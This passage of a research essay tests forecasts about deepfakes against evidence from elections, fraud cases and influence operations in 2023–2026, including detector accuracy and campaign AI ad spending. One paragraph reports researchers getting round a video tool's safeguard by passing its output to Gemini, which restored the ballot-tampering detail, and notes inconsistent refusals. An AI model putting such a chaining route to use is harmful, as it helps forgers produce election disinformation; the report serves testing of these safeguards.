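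Four months earlier, Slovakia had come close to the scenario that Chesney and Citron described in 2018. Two days before its parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake recording spread that seemed to implicate the leading pro-European candidate in electoral fraud. His pro-Russian opponent won, but no one can say how much the recording contributed. Simon and Altay (2025) point out in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that distrust of institutions and sympathy for Russia were already strong in Slovakia, and could explain both the result and why people shared the clip.

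### The Arup fraud

Also in January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering company Arup joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about US$25 million, to the fraudsters' accounts. Hong Kong police described the case in February, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

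The employee had at first suspected that the message requesting a secret transaction was a fraud, but the familiar faces on the call removed the doubt. Realism matters most in cases like this, because a fraudster has to convince someone who has good reason to be suspicious, whereas a partisan may share a crude video because it supports what he already believes. Slowing or recaptioning old footage would also be a hard way to stage such a meeting. The Arup case shows why the cheapfakes thesis, which is about disinformation campaigns, does not extend to fraud.

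The surrender video, the robocall and the Arup call were all aimed at particular people or a particular moment, but a tailored deepfake in Hwang's sense also requires a custom model. The robocall plainly did not need one. Public accounts of the other two do not establish what software the makers used, so neither can confirm his forecast. Hwang was right that a few well-aimed fakes could matter more than a flood of them, but he expected them to be dangerous because detectors would miss fakes made with an unfamiliar model. In these cases the makers' main advantage was a way to reach their audience, through a hacked website, an automated telephone service or an invitation to a company meeting.

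### What governments did with cheap deepfakes

Hwang could still be right if states had built better models without anyone noticing. US intelligence agencies looked for this in 2024 and did not find it. *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024), from ODNI, the office that coordinates those agencies, said the danger from foreign AI content depended on whether foreign actors could get round the restrictions built into many AI tools without detection, develop sophisticated models of their own, and target and distribute the results well. It judged them "behind in each of these three areas" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024). Officials also told CyberScoop that Russia, China and Iran lagged in producing convincing material that could fool existing detection tools.

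This is the most direct evidence on Hwang's forecast about tailored deepfakes, and it counts against that forecast, at least up to September 2024. It covers only what US agencies could see as of 45 days before the vote. The remark about detection tools supports his other forecast, that detectors could cope with common fakes, though only if platforms run them in time.

Governments did use deepfakes, however. Connecticut Public (2024) reported that Russia produced the most AI content aimed at the US election. An official at a briefing called AI an "accelerant" of influence operations and "not yet a revolutionary influence tool". On the eve of Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024, more than 100 videos appeared in which synthetic news presenters attacked the incumbent president. The Diplomat's *AI Propaganda and the China-US Race for Influence* (2025) links them to China's security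 services. It describes Chinese videos of this kind as often low-budget and slightly uncanny, and says the strategy is quantity over quality.

The Taiwan videos fit Hwang's forecast that the balance of costs and benefits would shift towards deepfakes, since a state now found them worth making in bulk. But Hwang also expected well-resourced campaigns to build something special and leave the common tools to amateurs, whereas here a state with money and engineers chose a cheap product.

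Low production costs may not have given such campaigns much influence. Lee Foster, who had estimated the cost of synthetic media at FireEye in 2020, told CNN four years later that generative AI had made foreign operations more efficient, but that there was no evidence it had made them more effective. He said propagandists had rarely struggled to create content and that their difficulty was reaching enough of the right people.

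### The 78 cases

More than half the world's population lived in countries that held major elections in 2024, and forecasters had warned of a "deepfake deluge", according to *Generative Propaganda* (2025). Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, checked the forecast in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, using all 78 entries in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections. They sorted the entries by whether the maker intended to deceive, then estimated how much it would have cost to make something similar to the deceptive ones without AI.

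Kapoor and Narayanan found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. The largest group of these came from campaigns. Candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of them they seemed to be trying to improve the material rather than mislead anyone. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, typed messages and had a clone of his voice read them to voters. In Venezuela, journalists presented the news through synthetic avatars to avoid government retaliation. Kapoor and Narayanan also counted wrong answers from chatbots as non-deceptive, though these can mislead voters and are not deepfakes. The finding that half the cases lacked deceptive intent therefore depends partly on what *WIRED* chose to list.

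For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a photo editor, video editor or voice actor could have produced a similar fake for no more than a few hundred dollars. A human impersonator could have recorded the Biden message, for instance. One video in the database turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI. Four of the deceptive cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces. Kapoor and Narayanan excluded these from their argument because a more sophisticated video might well deceive more victims.

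Cheapfakes were also more common. The News Literacy Project, an American educational organisation, found them seven times as often as AI-generated content in its collection of misinformation about the 2024 US election. Someone slowed Vice President Kamala Harris's speech so that she seemed to slur her words, as had been done to Pelosi five years earlier. In India, an editor cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, making him appear to predict his opponent's victory.

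This strongly supports Hwang's claim that propagandists had cheaper methods that worked. The cost estimate is less decisive, because someone who could have made a fake without AI might not have done so. Carpenter needed 20 minutes and a dollar, while hiring an impersonator means finding one who is good enough, paying more, and trusting another person with a plan that may be illegal. A few hundred dollars wouldn't deter a government making one video, but it would deter some pranksters, and it adds up for a campaign that wants a hundred videos.

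The database also includes only cases that someone noticed and reported. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it may have many gaps, though a separate list from the German Marshall Fund, a policy organisation, began earlier and had only 133 entries. Both lists would miss a tailored deepfake that worked as Hwang feared, because everyone would take it for a real recording.

### Simon and Altay's review

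Simon, Altay and Mercier predicted in *Misinformation reloaded* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation would prove overblown. Two of them returned to the question after the elections, and their 2025 review concludes that the prediction held. Their evidence covers far more material than the *WIRED* list.

| Material counted | Share made with AI |
|---|---|
| 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India | About 1 percent |
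| Items fact-checkers examined in Bangladesh | 1.9 percent |
| The News Literacy Project's US election collection | About 6 percent |
| Misinformation that fact-checkers identified on Meta's platforms during major elections | Under 1 percent |
| 1,695 fact-checks by Logically Facts | 1.35 percent |

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, likewise confirmed only 16 viral cases of deepfakes or other AI disinformation in the 2024 UK general election, and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined.

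Simon and Altay explain these results much as Hwang did in the primer, but they draw on more research. A fake has to reach people who are already overwhelmed with messages and then change their minds. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on how Americans voted in general elections. People who consume misinformation mostly seek it out, and crude material satisfies them. The source also matters, so a shaky clip from the BBC will convince more viewers than a flawless one from a stranger.

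The counts have the same weakness as the *WIRED* database, because fact-checkers choose what to examine and can label only the AI content they recognise. They also measure how common deepfakes were rather than how much they mattered, so the Biden robocall and the Slovak recording each count once, however many people heard them.

Experiments come closer to measuring effect. In one of the largest, which Helmus describes, Wittenberg and colleagues (2021) showed more than 7,000 people false claims as either video or text. Participants were more likely to believe that an event had happened if they saw the video, but the video had only a small effect on their attitudes and intentions. The result begins to answer the question Hwang left open about realism, although people may respond differently to a video from a friend than to one in a study.

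Simon and Altay accept that they need much better data, but they argue that if AI fakes had swayed large numbers of voters, there would be traces such as unexplained gaps between polls and results. That argument is reasonable for a landslide but not for a close race, where a shift smaller than the polls' normal error could decide the result. Their conclusion is suitably limited, since they say the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtle ones. The evidence also comes mainly from democracies.

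In a footnote, Simon and Altay concede that AI will probably replace some cheapfakes, now that a convincing deepfake takes minutes to make. They leave open whether the more polished versions will persuade more people or look too perfect to believe.

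## Cheap AI generation in 2025 and 2026

The face-swap software Hwang described in 2020 had to be trained on a person's face before it could produce a fake of them. By 2025, anyone could type a request into a general-purpose model that a company had already trained and get a picture, a short video or a cloned voice within minutes. This removed most of the practical limits Hwang named, so 2025 and 2026 are a harder test of his argument than 2020 or 2024.

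Most of the new image generators are diffusion models. Engineers train one by adding random noise to millions of captioned pictures, in amounts ranging from light grain to pure static, and adjusting a neural network until it can predict the noise. Because the network receives the caption along with the noisy picture, it learns which shapes go with which words. To make a new picture, the software starts from static and removes the predicted noise in many small steps, with the user's request in place of the caption. Video models typically do this for a sequence of frames together, which helps a face stay the same from one frame to the next.

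Voice cloning works similarly. Engineers train a model on recordings of thousands of speakers. In one common design, one network converts a short sample of a new voice into a list of numbers that represents it, and another uses those numbers to generate speech from any text in a similar voice. The user supplies the sample and the text but doesn't need to train a model.

### Which of Hwang's limits remain

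Forgers now spend almost no time training a model. Generating a fake takes minutes, so they can react to the news, and intelligence agencies have little time to discover the plan.

The need for footage has shrunk almost as much. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that researchers at the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, tested popular AI tools that year, and every one produced convincing false content. The results included a person stuffing ballots into a drop box, a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters, and a raid on a voter registration drive. Fakes like these need no footage of a target, because they show an invented event or document. A fake of a private person still needs a photograph or a recording, but many people have already posted enough of both.

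AI-generated media now costs very little to produce, but reaching an audience can still be expensive. The large sums that American campaigns spent on AI advertisements in 2026 paid for showing them to voters.

The human scriptwriter in Hwang's assessment is no longer necessary either. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles. People still chose the aim and the outlets, but ChatGPT's prose was good enough for real editors to publish.

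Forgers who use commercial models face a newer obstacle, because the company can refuse their requests. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) reports that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of US politicians in the month before the 2024 election. Such refusals were inconsistent in the Brennan tests two years later. The video tool Runway produced a scene of someone tampering with mail ballots but replaced the ballots with ordinary post. The researchers then gave the picture to Google's Gemini, which put the ballots back. Meta AI made a fake executive order in October that it had refused to make in April, although it garbled some of the text. ChatGPT had improved, and answered requests about election fraud with cartoons. These refusals don't affect someone who runs an openly released model on their own computer.

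### Canada's 2025 election

In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) measured how common AI images were instead of relying on cases that journalists had noticed. They collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, around the vote on 28 April. They found the posts on X by searching for election keywords and left out retweets and accounts with fewer than 100 followers. A detector classified each image as real or synthetic.

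The detector flagged 5.9 percent of the images overall, 7.9 percent of those on X, 3.3 percent on Reddit and 2.2 percent on Bluesky. Livernoche and colleagues call all of these deepfakes, a term they use for any AI image, including jokes and artwork that nobody would mistake for a photograph. A language model sorted the flagged posts by apparent purpose and classed 49.4 percent as benign or non-political. Many of the non-political ones were simple logo edits or overlays.

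Few people saw the rest. Flagged images received 0.5 percent of the views on X, and politically harmful ones received 0.1 percent. Most of the accounts that posted many of them had small followings. This is better evidence than the fact-checkers' counts from 2024, because the researchers checked every image in their sample, not only those that drew complaints. It still leaves out video, private messages and audio, the format of both the Slovak recording and the Biden robocall.

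Realistic images that imitated news photographs did not fit the pattern. They were less common but drew more views than most of the other political categories. This is modest evidence against the sceptics' view of realism, but it is only a comparison between categories, and the realistic images may have differed in subject as well as style.

### The 2026 US midterms

American campaigns used far more AI in 2026 than in any earlier election. Political scientists who track campaign advertising began counting AI ads that year. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) reported at least $19.7 million in spending on them by late May. The project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) listed at least 164 ads by early September. By mid-October, spending had reached $137 million, according to the project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows*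 (2026), and the number of ads had passed 220, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026).

In *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, published after the vote, Deck (2026) cited a higher total from the fact-checking outlet Poynter. That total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 on such ads in the 2024 cycle. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the ads.

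These sums are still small beside the rest of American campaign advertising. In Senate races alone, ads benefiting the two parties' candidates cost $463 million in the two weeks to 11 October. But the count probably understates AI use, because the Wesleyan researchers rely on disclaimers, press reports and suspicious visuals, so they miss AI use that leaves no visible trace.

The count also mixes deceptive ads with showmanship, because it includes any ad that AI "generated or enhanced". *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) describes many of the ads as relying on humour and exaggeration. Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, appeared as Batman, and Steve Hilton, who ran for governor of California, appeared as a gladiator, both in scenes that voters could recognise as invented without a label.

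In September, 69 percent of the ads on the list carried no AI disclaimer, which Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame on a patchwork of state laws. The 69 percent figure measures disclosure and doesn't show how many ads were deceptive, since an unlabeled Batman video fools nobody, while a realistic fake might fool many people even if it carries a small label.

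Some deepfakes in the Texas Senate race between Ken Paxton and James Talarico were less harmless. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, used one to illustrate the risks and reported that experts worried voters would begin to doubt real footage as well. Talarico, who won, was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year.

Javaid (2026) concludes in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the ads failed. Republicans paid for most of them and lost heavily, and their strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. The results show that AI ads don't reliably win elections, but they don't rule out an effect. Talarico might have won by more without the ads, and a national swing against one party would hide a small benefit to its candidates.

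Hwang wrote about covert propaganda, while the AI-generated content in the midterms was mostly ads whose sponsors had to identify themselves. The midterms support his forecast that the balance of costs and benefits would shift towards AI, but they provide little evidence of whether AI helps someone who wants to deceive.

### What influence operations did with the tools

Covert campaigns have also taken up AI, mainly to produce more material. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy work for Graphika, whose analyst Camille François had called fabrication inefficient in 2019. They reviewed nine operations, most of them favourable to Russia or China, and found that AI had made such campaigns faster, cheaper and larger, but not good. They thought AI had lowered the standard of polish, although researchers had expected more sophisticated operations.

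The mistakes were often basic. CopyCop, a Russia-linked operation that set up more than 200 websites in 2025, sometimes published articles that still contained instructions to the language model. A network very likely based in China, which Graphika named Falsos Amigos, rewrote stories from the state broadcaster CGTN to hide their source, but some of its thumbnails still showed the CGTN logo. Ahead of the 2024 Olympics, the pro-Russian operation Overload promoted an AI-made film with a fake Tom Cruise.

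Graphika judged that few real people engaged with this material, but the evidence for that is less clear than the evidence about its quality. Shadow Play, a pro-China network, published more than 4,500 video essays, and its channels drew 120 million views. Graphika discounts those views because some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. But people can watch a video without commenting, and the French agency that monitors foreign interference thought CopyCop had already become highly visible. The known operations may also be unrepresentative, since careless ones are the easiest to catch. Leaked papers from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe a much more advanced system for profiling users and tailoring messages to them, although Graphika had not seen convincing evidence of such a campaign in use.

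The Iranian operation is the best counterexample to Graphika's description of low-quality content. Its operatives tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, who in 2019 had expected funny memes to be a bigger problem than deepfakes, said the stories "looked and felt and read authentic" enough for legitimate outlets to publish them. Publication in real newspapers gave the operatives an audience and the benefit of the newspapers' credibility. How many readers believed the stories is unknown.

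Most of that deception was written text rather than deepfaked recordings, so it fits Hwang's forecast about false identities better than his forecast about video. But he had imagined conversational agents that argued with users on social media, while the invented reporters only had to persuade a few editors.

Interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India, reported in *Generative Propaganda*, help explain why political deepfakes remained a minority of AI use even after they became cheap. The interviewees included fact-checkers, officials, political consultants and influencers. The research took place in Taiwan around its January 2024 election and in India that June, so the interviews describe tools from before 2025. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious because a hidden fake could bring legal trouble or damage their reputation. They wanted to persuade people, and an openly synthetic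 video of a popular leader could do that.

This challenges the reasoning in Hwang's primer, which treats the choice of method mostly as a matter of money and effort. A political consultant may avoid even a free deceptive deepfake for fear of losing clients. A foreign intelligence service has much less to fear from local courts or public embarrassment, so *Generative Propaganda* predicts that these social restraints will do little against foreign campaigns.

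People who tracked propaganda in Taiwan worried more about how common an opinion appeared to be than about any single fake. A campaign that posts the same message from a thousand accounts is easy to spot because the copies match. A language model can reword the message a thousand times, so the posts look like the views of separate people. The same tools translate the message and turn it into audio or video, and none of this requires a realistic picture of anyone.

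### When the deepfake is the cheap option

By 2025, AI was often the cheapest method for Hwang's pragmatic propagandist, and the operations in Graphika's review chose it because it was fast and cheap. His reasoning about cost still holds, but it no longer supports his conclusion that propagandists would have little use for deepfakes.

Old footage with a false caption still costs nothing, and it has the advantage of being real. But the propagandist has to find footage that suits the story. When none exists, as with the voter registration raid that never happened, generating a scene is easier.

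Some recent fakes also fall between the two categories. Graphika found YouTube channels that paired stock photographs with AI-made voices of Oprah Winfrey, Barack Obama and other celebrities praising India's rise. The voices are technically deepfakes, but the videos are closer to cheapfakes in price, effort and quality, and listeners could easily tell that many of the voices were fake. The distinction still matters for detection, but it no longer reliably shows how much work went into a fake.

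### Whether detectors kept up

Hwang's forecast about detection depended on plentiful training examples, which Livernoche and colleagues had. They trained their detector on more than five million images, including about one million they made by feeding captions of real photographs to widely used generators. They then tested it on 1,220 hand-checked images from the same social media data. It correctly identified 99.2 percent of the real images and 77.9 percent of the fakes.

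A detector that misses more than one fake in five does not keep common deepfakes "largely at bay". Its low rate of false alarms is more impressive, but may still be too high where fakes are rare. Suppose a platform has 20,000 image posts, one in 200 is an AI fake, and the detector performs as well as it did in the Canadian test.

| | Posts | Flagged by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| AI fakes | 100 | 78 |
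| Real images | 19,900 | 159 |
| Total | 20,000 | 237 |

About two thirds of the flagged posts would be real. AI images were much more common in the Canadian sample, and the same calculation suggests that only about one flagged image in eight was real there, so the detector was well suited to measuring how common AI images were in that sample. The exact figures are uncertain because the false-alarm rate is based on only about eight mistakes.

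There is little sign that X removed the AI images in the study. Six months later, 13.8 percent of the flagged posts had disappeared, compared with 13.0 percent of the others. Many of the flagged posts were harmless, so X had no reason to remove them all, but mass deletion evidently did not cause their low reach. Hwang was right that common deepfakes would have limited reach, and detection does not seem to be the reason in this case.

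Ordinary users have even less help. Hwang wanted everyone to have access to easy detection tools, and many people already have a chatbot. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that the Brennan researchers gave AI-made images, audio and video to six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and asked whether the material was authentic. Most of the chatbots answered wrongly, sometimes about images they had generated themselves.

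The test shows that being able to generate a fake does not make a chatbot able to recognise one. To do so, it would need access to a hidden mark or a record of what its company's generator had produced. The test is not a fair measure of the best detection software, since general chatbots are not trained specifically for the task. California now requires companies to attach information about an image's origin and to offer free detection tools. When the researchers repeated their test after the law took effect, the chatbots still failed. By then, Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures.

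### Fakes of particular people

Livernoche and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from a few believable, well-timed fabrications rather than a flood of AI images. They base this on the attention that realistic images received, but they did not measure whether anyone believed the images.

Graphika found that two Russia-aligned operations, Overload and Undercut, reached few people beyond their own accounts and existing sympathisers. Operation Overload has used AI-made voices and altered video to impersonate European security officials and politicians, and it also poses as journalists, researchers and fact-checkers. One of its posts claimed that Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, was unfit to lead because of a supposed medical condition. Undercut attacked Sandu and the governing party with AI cartoons and videos before the September 2025 parliamentary election. Both operations had famous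 targets and cheap tools, but they lacked a trusted channel like the local newspapers the Iranian operatives used or the video call the Arup fraudsters set up.

The election studies are badly suited to counting sexual deepfakes. The Canadian researchers had no separate category for sexual images, and their sample would have included a fake of a private woman only if the post also concerned the election. Low figures for the reach of political deepfakes therefore don't show that the kind of abuse Rana Ayyub suffered is rare. Researchers can study the makers of sexual deepfakes, who, like fraudsters, gather in large online communities. *Generative Propaganda* identifies no comparable public forum for the makers of political deepfakes.
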